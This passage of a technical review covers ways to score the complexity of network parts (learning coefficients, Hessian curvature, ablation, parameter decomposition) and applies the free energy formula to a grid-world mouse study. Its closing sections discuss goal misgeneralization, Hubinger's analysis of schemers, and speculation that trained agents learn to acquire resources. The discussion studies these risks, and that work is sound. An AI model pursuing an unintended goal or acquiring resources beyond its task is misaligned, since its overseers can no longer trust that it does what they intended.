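They then compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, and found matches for 259 of the 510. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this rate, because an SAE can assign several features to one token while their method puts each token in at most one cluster. The clusters also persisted when they recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found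 only 241 to 358, possibly because sampling is harder in larger models or because more patterns overlap.

These clusters show which predictions a network handles in similar ways. They don't have complexity scores, and their size can't serve as one, because a cluster with many tokens could reflect a simple rule. To get a score, we could use a cluster's tokens as the data and estimate the data-refined LLC with all the weights free, but we would again have the problem that the network isn't at a minimum on those data.

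Cost may limit how far the method can scale, because each component needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure all 384 attention heads in one saved copy of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model.

### Using susceptibilities to make predictions

Predictions that researchers can check would be better evidence for the method. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to find changes in the training data that should produce a chosen change inside the network, such as a change in how the induction circuit forms. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce biases in reward models, which learn to score answers according to people's preferences. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues used susceptibilities to predict the conditions under which particular inputs are most informative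 for learning, and confirmed a prediction by experiment.

These applications test whether susceptibilities give accurate information about how networks respond to data, not whether the scores measure complexity. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that the theory differs from ordinary training, because a susceptibility describes an average over weight settings near the current ones, not what the network would do if training continued on the new data. The same paper notes that the framework doesn't address whether the response would be the same if someone repeated the training.

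### Reading circuits from the allowed loss

Dmitry Vaintrob has proposed a third approach, which doesn't require choosing a feature or a kind of data. It starts from the fact that a network needs less information if it is allowed to make more mistakes. In *The generalization phase diagram*, the first essay in a series on the subject, Vaintrob gives the example of a program that conjugates French verbs. A rule for regular verbs covers many cases with little code, while each irregular verb needs its own entry, so a good programmer who runs short of memory deletes irregular verbs first.

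We can apply the same reasoning to a network made of circuits. Each circuit has a complexity in bits and reduces the network's error by some factor. Its efficiency is the logarithm of that factor divided by its complexity. As we allow more error, the simplest adequate network loses its least efficient circuits first.

Each halving of a small tolerance takes about λ more bits. If complexity is graphed against the number of halvings, the slope therefore approaches the exact LLC as the tolerance goes to zero. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, a later essay in the series, proposes measuring the slope at every tolerance.

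For example, suppose a network consists of two circuits. The first has a complexity of 20 bits and halves the error ten times, so it uses 2 bits per halving. The second has a complexity of 60 bits and halves the error five times, so it uses 12 bits per halving. If we start with the full network and gradually allow more error, the slope should be 12 while the error doubles five times and the second circuit disappears, then 2 while the error doubles ten more times. A graph of the slope would have two flat stretches with a jump between them. Multiplying the height of each stretch by its length gives the circuits' complexities, 60 and 20 bits.

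If this worked on a real network, we could measure a circuit's complexity without knowing which weights it uses. But circuits with the same efficiency would share one flat stretch of the graph, so we would learn only their total complexity. The graph also wouldn't tell us what a circuit does. To find that out, *Memorization-generalization in practice* suggests studying the sampled networks at each level. A test that detects a circuit should stop working once the random changes have destroyed the circuit.

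In practice, one would vary *n*β, which controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss. Physicists call this tempering, because lowering *n*β is like heating a physical system. A commenter on the essay objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which doesn't affect the LLC. This is correct for the exact LLC, but the proposed graph has to come from estimates at finite temperatures, which do change with *n*β.

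This dependence makes the flat stretches harder to interpret. Suppose a component has ten weights in steep directions (*c* = 1,000) and a thousand in very shallow ones (*c* = 0.000001), all independent, with a pull of γ = 1. By the one-weight formula, the estimate stays close to 5 as *n*β rises from 1 to 100, and reaches about 500 when *n*β is 100 million. The graph would have a clear jump due only to the difference in steepness, even though nothing in the example corresponds to two circuits.

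The argument also assumes that circuits contribute independently, so their complexities add and their reductions in error multiply. Attention heads that only work together, such as those in the induction circuit, don't fit this assumption. Vaintrob acknowledges that the division into separate circuits breaks down even in simple cases. The graph of complexity against allowed error would still exist, but we couldn't use it to identify individual circuits.

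Limited data would also hide some circuits. With *D* training examples, a network can always gain 1/*D* in accuracy by memorizing one more example, which adds a small fixed amount of complexity. Rules that gain less accuracy per unit of complexity than memorization wouldn't appear in the graph.

### What researchers have tested

Modular addition is the best-studied case. A circuit that memorizes one sum has a small, fixed complexity and improves one answer, while a general circuit has a complexity proportional to the prime *p* and improves all *p*² answers. The general circuit therefore improves about *p* times as many answers per unit of complexity, so heating a network that contains both kinds of circuit should destroy the memorized answers first.

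The 2023 experiments in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, described earlier, support part of this picture, because the estimates for each kind of circuit grew with *p* as predicted. The picture also explains why extra general circuits barely changed the estimates. Several identical circuits have more total complexity than one, but they reduce the error proportionally more, so the slope doesn't change. The write-up instead attributes this result to the geometry of the low-loss region, and the result doesn't favor either explanation. The write-up also reports that networks with several circuits tend to have a much lower loss than the circuits' separate contributions would predict. This counts against the assumption that circuits act independently, even in a task that seems well suited to it.

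Vaintrob regards modular addition as a confirmed case, but the write-up doesn't report a sweep over temperatures. It compares networks that had mostly learned one method or the other, so it doesn't show flat stretches with jumps between them in a single network.

Training can't replace such a sweep, because it doesn't simply add circuits in order of efficiency. In modular addition, networks often memorize many answers before they learn the general method, even though memorizing is less efficient. Vaintrob suggests that training favors small circuits, while tempering depends only on efficiency. A direct test could involve training one network on a rule with a known number of exceptions, then raising the temperature and checking whether the exceptions fail first and whether the estimated slope falls at the same point.

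## Other ways to score a part: curvature, ablation and learned pieces

Some ways of scoring part of a network take less compute than the LLC. They measure how sharply the loss curves at the trained weights, or how much worse the network does without the part. Other methods search the weights for better parts than attention heads, and researchers then have to determine how complex each one is.

### Curvature

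The Hessian of the loss is a square table with one row and one column for each weight. Each diagonal entry is a second derivative that measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight moves alone. The other entries measure how moving one weight changes the loss's slope with respect to another. To get the Hessian of a component, we freeze all the other weights and keep only the rows and columns for the component's weights.

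The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, or the total curvature. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. For the three two-weight losses from earlier, with both weights at zero, the values for *a* alone, *b* alone and both together are:

| Loss | Trace | Half the rank | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 2, 2, 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
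| (*a* + *b*)² | 2, 2, 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| *a*²*b*² | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1/2 |

The traces of the parts always add up to the trace of the whole, because every diagonal entry belongs to exactly one part, so the trace can't show whether parts interact. The trace also depends on steepness. For the working pair with loss (*ab* − 1)², it is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, even though the network computes the same product. The rank is 1 at both points.

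The LLC is at least *r*/2, where *r* is the rank. Wang and colleagues sketch the proof. Near a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of two functions that share no coordinates. One is a quadratic bowl in *r* directions, and the other contains whatever is left. The LLC of such a sum is the sum of the two functions' LLCs. The bowl contributes *r*/2, and the other function contributes at least zero. The same argument works for a component with the other weights frozen, so the score of a component with *k* weights lies between *r*/2 and *k*/2.

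The gap between the bound and the score comes from directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. In the model with two fair coins, the rank is 1 and the bound is 1/2. The score is 3/4 because the rank does not count the direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power.

### Head-by-head results

A head with 33,000 weights has a Hessian *H* with about a billion entries, so researchers estimate its trace without computing the full matrix. They draw a random vector *v* whose entries are each +1 or −1 and calculate *v*ᵀ*Hv*. On average, the off-diagonal terms cancel, leaving the trace. Wang and colleagues used 50 such vectors and 100 samples of text for each estimate. Changing these numbers mainly affected the noise, whereas LLC estimates need careful tuning.

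Wang and colleagues tracked the trace of every head in their two-layer transformer through training, and it partly separated the head types. In layer 0, the current-token head stood out by the size of its trace, and the multigram heads peaked at around the same time. In layer 1, induction head 1:7 peaked later than the rest, but the curve of the other induction head, 1:6, could be mistaken for a multigram head's. Several curves had noisy plateaus where the LLC curves had clear peaks. The traces on computer code were noisier still, and the researchers consider them inconclusive.

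By the end of training, ranking the heads by trace gave an order similar to ranking them by LLC estimate. Wang and colleagues point out that the trace uses second derivatives at one setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby settings. The two methods are therefore unlikely to share numerical errors, which makes their agreement informative.

The agreement is weaker evidence that either of them measures complexity. If the loss is roughly quadratic and all directions are shallow, an LLC estimate with the attention-head settings is about 0.075 times the trace. The two measures differ mainly in steep directions. With small enough steps, a quadratic direction adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate, however steep it is, but its contribution to the trace has no limit. This could explain why the trace of the whole network kept rising late in training after the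 LLC had mostly leveled off.

Wang and colleagues also tried the Fisher information matrix, but only for the whole network. This matrix can be calculated like the Hessian, but on text that the network itself generates. Its trace followed roughly the same path as the Hessian's, with more noise, so they didn't pursue it.

The rank should be the better measure in theory, but it is harder to estimate. In a real network, few directions are likely to have exactly zero curvature, so a researcher has to choose a threshold and count the directions with curvature above it. Wang and colleagues found no obvious gap between curvature values where they could set the threshold. They tried a fixed threshold of 500 and one that moved with the largest curvature in the network, which reached about 5,000. The two thresholds gave different results, and neither revealed the known stages of training. Wang and colleagues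 call the results inconclusive and did not estimate the rank for single heads.

The threshold may be part of the problem. With the attention-head settings, a direction with a curvature of about 6.7 gets half its true score in an LLC estimate. If the loss is on the same scale in both calculations, a threshold of 500 excludes every direction with a curvature less than about 75 times that value. Such a count is a poor measure of how many directions the data constrain. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the rank on a network small enough to calculate every curvature exactly.

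### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output, while keeping all the weights at their trained values, and records how much the loss rises. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the output with its average (mean ablation), with zero (zero ablation), and with the component's output on a different text (resampling ablation).

Zero, mean and resampling ablation can give different scores for the same component. If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every text, zero ablation removes that vector, which later layers may depend on, while mean and resampling ablation change nothing. Suppose another head outputs +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half. Mean ablation sets its output to 0, a value it never produces, and resampling gives it the wrong sign half of the time. If the harm grows with the square of the error, resampling does twice as much harm here as mean ablation.

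In the two-layer transformer, the three versions of ablation produced curves with mostly similar shapes. Resampling separated the head types best, and only its final order of heads closely matched the order of the LLC estimates. During training, ablation was better at showing that head 0:0 differed from the other multigram heads, while the LLC estimates made induction head 1:6 and the current-token head easier to pick out. Ablation also takes much less compute because it doesn't need a sampler.

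Despite the matching order, a part can be important without being complex, or complex without being important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an important part that is very simple. The researchers divided the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces, using a method described below, and studied how the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Removing all but one of the pieces involved in the last layer's attention output lowered the probability of the bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece essentially destroyed the prediction. The researchers think this piece acts as a bias that sets the typical size of the model's activity, and that it doesn't do any sophisticated computation.

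For the opposite case, imagine a component that stores a thousand rare facts, one in each of a thousand independent weights. Each weight has a trained value of 1, and moving it by a distance *v* adds 0.000001 · *v*² to the loss, because the fact hardly ever comes up. Compare this component with a single weight that also has a trained value of 1 but adds *v*² to the loss:

| Measure | One steep weight | 1,000 shallow weights |
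|---|---|---|
| Exact LLC | 1/2 | 500 |
| Half the Hessian rank | 1/2 | 500 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 0.002 |
| Rise in loss when the weights are set to zero | 1 | 0.001 |
| LLC estimate with the attention-head settings | 0.12 | 0.00015 |

The store of facts is a thousand times as complex as the single weight by the exact score, but a thousand times less important by ablation. The LLC estimate ranks the two in the same order as ablation and the trace, the reverse of the exact order. We would expect the close match between LLC estimates and ablation in the two-layer transformer if steepness largely determined both. The match doesn't show whether the heads' exact scores would come in the same order.

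### An earlier measure based on resetting weights

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) proposed a measure that combines ideas from both approaches in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*. They reset one part of a trained network to its values from before training and left the rest alone. Resetting some parts badly hurt the network's performance, and they called these parts critical. They use "module" to mean any part someone has chosen, so the name doesn't imply that the network is modular.

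They turned this observation into a complexity measure based on the shape of the valleys in the loss landscape that connect a part's initial weights to its trained ones. They wanted to explain why some network designs do better than others on new data, and the measure succeeded in some comparisons where older ones had failed. Like the weight-refined LLC, it freezes the rest of the network. But it also depends on the initial weights, which the LLC ignores, so two networks with identical trained weights could get different values.

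### Searching for pieces of weight space

All these measures can be applied to any part the researcher chooses. Parameter decomposition instead looks for a good way to divide the network. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parameter components and tries to choose them so that the network needs only a few on any one input. Each component is a vector in weight space, so several components can contribute to the same weight.

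Suppose that usually only one input is nonzero in the toy network that copies two inputs through two shared neurons. Such a search could then find two pieces of four weights each. The first piece has the two weights leading out of the first input and the two leading into the first output, and the second piece has the rest. When the second input is zero, we can shrink or remove the whole second piece without affecting either output. Removing only one of its two weights into the second output would make that output wrong, because the contributions of the two neurons would no longer cancel. Even when both inputs are nonzero, removing the whole second piece leaves the first output correct.

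Whether the two jobs separate therefore depends on the test. Removing one piece leaves the other job intact, but slightly changing one of that piece's incoming weights disturbs both outputs. The LLC is based on small changes, so with this division the pieces' scores still don't add up to the whole network's score. Each piece scores 3/2 with the other frozen, for a total of 3, while the whole network scores 2. Dividing the network by neurons also gave a total of 3.

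Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a practical way to run the search. An earlier method had made every piece as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. The 2025 method builds pieces from rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of a layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. It repeats four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
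2. For each input, use a second network to predict how necessary each rank-one matrix is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each rank-one matrix by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and run the network with the result.
4. Adjust the matrices and the predictions so that the output stays close to the original, the predicted importances are low, and the matrices still add up to the original weights.

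The random multipliers in step 3 keep the search from producing a separate piece for every text in the data, each of which reproduces the right output for that text but has nothing to do with how the network works. Switching all the other pieces fully off would leave that output intact, but random multipliers leave many of them partly on, which spoils it.

The method recovered the mechanisms of several toy networks whose workings the researchers already knew. It had not yet been tried on a full language model.

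### The pieces of a small language model

The 2026 work by Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter and applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. Their method tries random multipliers and also searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage, so they call it adversarial parameter decomposition. They also added a penalty on pieces the network needs very often, to discourage the method from merging unrelated functions into one piece.

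The search used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available rank-one matrices. At each position in a text, the network needed an average of 205. When the researchers repeated the search with between half and four times as many matrices, the number used barely changed. This is some evidence that the number reflects the network and not just the researchers' settings.

The pieces in the attention layers don't follow the boundaries between heads. For example, one head in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but several of the layer's other heads also attend to recent tokens. One pair of pieces, spread over all the heads, accounts for much of this behavior. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. If this is common, the score of a single attention head covers parts of several behaviors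 and doesn't fully cover any of them.

The researchers also edited one piece that was active on the first characters of emoticons, which made the model complete them as surprised faces, though they had picked this example because few pieces seemed to be involved. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects.

The division is far from exact. The original network has a loss of 2.71. With all the pieces switched on the loss is 2.72, but with only the pieces marked as necessary it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original network reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. The adversarial test, which searches for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, is harder to pass. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions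 no longer resembled the original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good division should survive every such attack. Circuits that a network isn't using can each add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an adversary can prevent this by removing only the circuits that push in one direction. However, they restricted the search to combinations that did harm across a whole batch of texts, so the failures aren't just accidents of a single text. They don't know how much robustness to require, but they expect better methods could achieve substantially more of it.

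### How complex is one piece?

The simplest measure of a piece's complexity is its rank, or how many rank-one matrices it contains. Bushnaq and colleagues use this when they group rank-one matrices into larger parameter components. They look for the grouping with the lowest total cost, where a component adds

*s* · (log₂ *k* + α · *r*).

Here *s* is the number of positions at which the network needs the component, *k* is the number of components and *r* is the component's rank. The term log₂ *k* is the number of bits needed to identify which component the network is using, about 13 if there are 10,000. The term α · *r* is the length of the description of what the component contains.

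A component's rank depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses to weigh the two penalties against each other. For example, a network might be split into 10,000 components, including two rank-one matrices that are necessary equally often. If each is necessary 90% of the times the other is, merging them lowers the total penalty whenever α is below about 60. If they overlap only half of the time, α has to be below about 6.6. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully.

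Rank can also understate complexity. In one theoretical construction, eight separate circuits share the same source or target neurons, and the sum of their eight rank-one matrices still has rank one. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found a single rank-one matrix that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Their penalty on frequent use is meant to split such matrices, but they acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a piece is.

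Their argument for the form of the penalty is close to the theory behind the LLC. The more often the network uses a piece, the more precisely its numbers have to be specified, because an error does harm every time. If the harm grows with the square of the error, doubling the number of uses adds half a bit per number. Likewise, a weight with a score of 1/2 needs half a bit more each time the amount of data doubles. This suggests combining the two approaches by estimating the LLC while letting only the read and write directions of one piece vary. In a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank-one piece has 1,536 such numbers and one free direction, so its score could be anywhere up to 767.5, whereas rank would give every such piece a score of 1.

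### What each measure assumes

The main practical difference between these measures is how much has to be true of the network before the number means anything:

| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | What it assumes | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-refined LLC | The part's weights, slightly | All other weights | The network is at a minimum | How fast the low-loss volume shrinks |
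| Hessian trace | The part's weights, slightly | All other weights | Nothing about the part | Total curvature |
| Half the Hessian rank | The part's weights, slightly | All other weights | The network is at a minimum | A lower bound on the LLC |
| Ablation | The part's output | All weights | The part has an output to replace | How much the network relies on the part |
| Module criticality | The part's weights, between their initial and trained values | All other weights | The initial weights are known | The shape of the valley between the two settings |
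| Rank of a learned piece | The division into pieces | The sum of the pieces | Few pieces matter on any one input | How many rank-one matrices the piece contains |

Only parameter decomposition needs the network to have separable mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network could not be divided into functional units if it used all its mechanisms equally on every input. This requirement is weaker than modularity, because the mechanisms may interact a great deal when they are active together. But we learn something about how the network is organized from a successful decomposition, which we don't from the LLC or trace of an arbitrary set of weights.

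Researchers can test the premise once they have a proposed division. The adversarial search is one such test. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define another for networks that sort inputs into classes. They divide a network into smaller networks, each responsible for some of the classes, and require two things:

- The smaller networks, taken together, must nearly always give the same answer as the original on inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the predicted class.
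- The smaller networks must overlap little, and each must be clearly smaller than the original.

Without the requirement of low overlap, several near-copies of the original would pass. Decision boundaries matter because two networks can be equally accurate on a standard test set and still disagree on borderline cases. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues search for inputs whose top classes have nearly equal scores, and they also sample more broadly.

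Language transformers largely passed the test, while image classifiers often failed it. The language result is encouraging for parameter decomposition, but a network can split cleanly by output class even if the computations behind those classes don't correspond to separate pieces of weight space. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may have intrinsic barriers to decomposition, but the search may also have missed a good division.

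## Comparing whole networks that behave as if they had different goals

We can sometimes study the complexity of a goal without dividing a network into parts. If two whole networks of the same design behave as if they had different goals, we can estimate the LLC of each with all its weights free to vary. The difference between the two estimates won't depend on where we draw boundaries inside either network. We can then use the free energy formula to predict from this difference which network learning favors.

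### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every weight setting. After *n* data points, it multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−*nL*), where *L* is the setting's average loss on those data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To get the probability of a region of weight space, we add up the probabilities of all the settings in it. If the lowest loss in the region is *L*₀ and the low-loss volume is proportional to *t*^λ, the sum is proportional to e^(−*nL*₀) · *n*^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this sum:

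F = *nL*₀ + λ log *n* + smaller terms.

The smaller terms include one from the multiplicity and a constant that depends on the prior. The difference between two regions' free energies is the log odds between them, so a region whose free energy is lower by 7 is about 1,100 times as probable as the other.

The formula applies to regions of weight space because they are alternatives: a network can be in only one of them at a time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) divides weight space into such regions, and the one with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. Two attention heads exist in the same network, so they aren't alternatives, and there are no odds of one against the other. If we freeze the rest of the network, a version of the formula holds for the weight-refined LLC, but it compares two settings of the same head. Training doesn't freeze the rest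 of the network, and the scores of the parts need not add up to the score of the whole, so a lower score for one part doesn't guarantee a lower free energy for the whole network.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They replace the loss with the regret *G*, which is the difference between the highest average reward the agent could get and the average it actually gets. The number *n* now counts episodes, or attempts at the task, and the free energy is approximately

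F = *nG* + λ log *n*.

### When the preference switches

Suppose one policy, or way of acting, is simple but imperfect, and another is better but more complex. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra LLC of the complex one. The simple policy is more probable as long as δλ · log *n* is larger than *n* · δG. The preference switches at the number of episodes *n*\* for which

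*n*\* / log *n*\* = δλ / δG.

For example, if δλ = 20 and δG = 0.01, the ratio is 2,000 and *n*\* is about 19,800 episodes. The odds switch abruptly, from a thousand to one for the simple policy at about 19,000 episodes to a thousand to one against it at about 20,600. If the regret gap were ten times smaller, the switch would come at about 248,000 episodes.

The formula leaves out constants that can change when the switch happens. In the first example, adding 10 to one policy's free energy moves the switch by about 1,100 episodes. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay a switch or remove it. The units of reward also matter, because regret, unlike a loss measured in bits, has no natural scale. Doubling every reward would double δG and make the switch happen earlier, at about 9,100 episodes, without changing either policy's LLC.

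The more probable region doesn't always do best on new data, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) points out. In the simplest supervised case, a Bayesian learner's expected extra loss on new data is λ/*n*, which penalizes complexity less than the free energy does. With the same numbers, and a loss gap in place of the regret gap, the complex solution would predict new data better from about 2,000 data points onwards, but the learner would favor the simple one until about 19,800.

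### A mouse, a cheese and a corner

Elliott and colleagues used a small grid world to test whether reinforcement learning moves from simple policies to complex ones. The grid world is a simplified version of an environment that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits most of its training but isn't the one its designers intended.

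The agent is a mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid with walls around the edge. It can move up, down, left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a cheese. Each extra step reduces the reward by a fixed percentage. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α, the mixing parameter, and otherwise in the top-left corner.

At the two extremes, the agent learns a single destination. If the cheese is always in the corner (α = 0), it learns to go to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is always in a random cell (α = 1), nothing in training favors the corner. Elliott and colleagues therefore concentrated on values in between, and scored 25 networks that they trained from different random starting points with α = 0.6 and a 2% reduction per step. They had chosen these settings because they made it most likely that a run would pass through three phases:

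| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left, each with probability 1/2 | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

At each change of phase, the regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly. Elliott and colleagues detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. With other settings, some networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, so an agent can learn to seek the cheese without first heading for the corner.

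The phase 2 policy does fairly well by heading for the corner. When the cheese is in a random cell, the policy reaches it in 29% of episodes, because the cheese is sometimes level with the mouse or above and to the left of it. With α = 0.6, the policy succeeds in 57.5% of all episodes. Its average reward is about 0.49 and the best policy's is about 0.86, so its regret is about 0.37.

### What the difference between the scores includes

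The networks in phase 3, which go to the cheese, score about 200 more than those in phase 2, which go to the corner, but this difference includes the complexity of perception and navigation as well as that of the goal. An agent only has to keep moving up and left to reach the corner of an open grid, whereas to reach the cheese it has to find both the cheese and the mouse in the image and compare their positions.

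In Evan Hubinger's analysis of schemers, the systems differ only in their goals. An experiment closer to this analysis would compare two equally capable agents, such as one that seeks cheese and one that seeks another object that is just as easy to see. The score would still measure only how much more complex one whole network is than the other, not where the extra complexity lies.

The estimates also depend on how much reward an agent can lose. The score is 1,000 times the average extra regret under random changes to the weights, so a score of 329 means that the changes reduce a phase 3 network's reward by about 0.33 on average. That is almost the full difference between the best policy and heading for the corner, so these changes are much larger than the small perturbations in the definition of the LLC. An agent's average reward can't fall below zero, which limits the estimate to about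 490 in phase 2 and 860 in phase 3. Part of the rise between the phases could come from phase 3 networks having more reward to lose.

Elliott and colleagues also considered whether the estimated LLC might just be a linear function of the regret. They compared the slope between phases 1 and 2 with the slope between phases 2 and 3, and found a clear difference across the 23 runs (*p* ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a linear relationship, but the estimated LLC could still depend on the regret in a more complicated way.

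Elliott and colleagues also scored networks using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. This comes closer to the argument about schemers, because an agent that wants the corner and an agent that wants the cheese both have zero regret on these episodes. When regret is equal, the formula favors the network with the lower LLC at every *n*. The change from phase 2 to phase 3 often showed up as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope, so the score can reflect a difference that isn't visible in behavior on the scored episodes. But the estimates varied much more than before, within and between runs. They report no averages for the two phases on these episodes, so we can't tell from this result which goal is simpler.

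### The slow fall in the last phase

In every run, the estimated LLC fell gradually during the second half of phase 3, even though the mouse kept taking shortest paths to the cheese and its regret barely changed. The overall size of the weights kept growing, so shrinking weights didn't cause the fall. Elliott and colleagues' explanation is that training found simpler ways to represent the same policy.

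The score depends on how a particular set of weights carries out the whole policy. It can't be the complexity of the goal alone, because it changed while the goal apparently stayed the same. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) similarly links the LLC to the internal structure of simple computer programs, not just to their input-output behavior.

We could score a policy by the lowest LLC among all the weight settings that implement it. This is also the number that matters in the free energy formula when we compare regions of equally good settings. The exact LLC of any one trained network is then an upper limit on the policy's score, and training longer may lower that limit. The 25 runs show how loose the limit can be. If the phase 3 scores follow a bell curve, two networks from different runs would typically differ by almost 100, although both go straight to the cheese. If we compared only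 one network from each of two groups, we could easily mistake such a difference for a difference between goals.

The estimate may also have fallen for a reason other than a simpler representation. The network gives each move a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives a wrong move a probability of exactly zero. Suppose there are two possible moves, and the right move's lead in score over the wrong one grows from 5 to 7. The probability of the wrong move falls from 0.7% to 0.1%, which hardly changes the mouse's behavior, but the curvature of the regret falls about sevenfold. The same random changes to the weights would then do less harm, so the estimate would fall. The growth in the weights fits this explanation, since larger weights can produce larger leads. Tracking the leads alongside the estimate would help separate the two explanations.

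### What the formula predicts about goals

Elliott and colleagues use the formula to explain how a learner could favor a misaligned policy. If that policy is simpler than the intended one, a Bayesian learner will favor it until the switch point, which comes later when the regret gap δG is smaller. The gap is small when the two policies rarely lead to different results in training. In the grid world, the gap between heading for the corner and seeking the cheese is about 0.62α. If the estimated LLCs are accurate, the switch would come at about 4,600 episodes when α = 0.6 and about 420,000 when α = 0.01.

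Abdel Sadek and colleagues reached a related result without using the LLC. They proved that an agent trained to get nearly the highest average reward can still have the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough. They propose minimizing the worst-case expected regret instead, which penalizes a wrong goal even when the situations in which it fails are rare. In the formula, this raises the wrong goal's loss, so we don't need to know which goal is simpler.

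Elliott and colleagues also speculate that an agent trained on many different tasks might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each task. This is close to the argument that training favors schemers, but the grid world doesn't test it, because the mouse has no resources to acquire and its simplest policies involve less planning than the intended one.

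### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning that holds under certain conditions. Elliott and colleagues' version requires that no episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition is met if each action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a policy that is only locally optimal, as heading for the corner might be, the theorem requires a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary. The regret must also be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it can be written as a power series near every point.

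The mouse's network doesn't strictly meet these conditions. It uses ReLU units, whose output bends sharply at zero, so its regret isn't analytic. Its softmax output also always gives wrong moves some probability, so the network can only approach an optimal policy.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested the Bayesian prediction directly on a small network that has to pass six features through two neurons. The network's solutions correspond to regular polygons. A pentagon has an LLC of 7, while a hexagon has a lower loss but a higher LLC of 8.5. The theory predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. When the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

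Ordinary gradient descent on the same network also moved from solutions with high loss and low LLC to ones with lower loss and higher LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw it switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. They point out that two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for gradient descent to make the switch. They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each switch during training has a Bayesian counterpart, although some Bayesian switches may never occur in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the switches they saw and was inconclusive for two.

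The grid world results fit this hypothesis only qualitatively. Each training update used 9,600 episodes, so with the estimated LLCs and every episode counted once, the formula predicts that the mouse would switch from the corner to the cheese within the first update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in most detail, the mouse still wasn't seeking the cheese after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. Underestimating the LLC difference can't account for this delay, which would require a difference of more than 400,000, because the network has about 197,000 weights and its LLC therefore can't exceed about 99,000. The LLC difference could explain the delay only if each episode counts for far less in gradient descent than in the formula. Elliott and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions and leave its exact relation to gradient descent as an open problem.

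*Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not for stochastic gradient descent, although it cites work that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. According to Cullen and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent is close to Bayesian learning if the batches are small compared with the dataset and the gradient noise changes slowly as the weights change. Gradient descent then behaves like a sampler whose temperature rises with the step size. The comparison with Bayesian probabilities also assumes that training has reached equilibrium, which may not be true of a network that stops at an intermediate policy.

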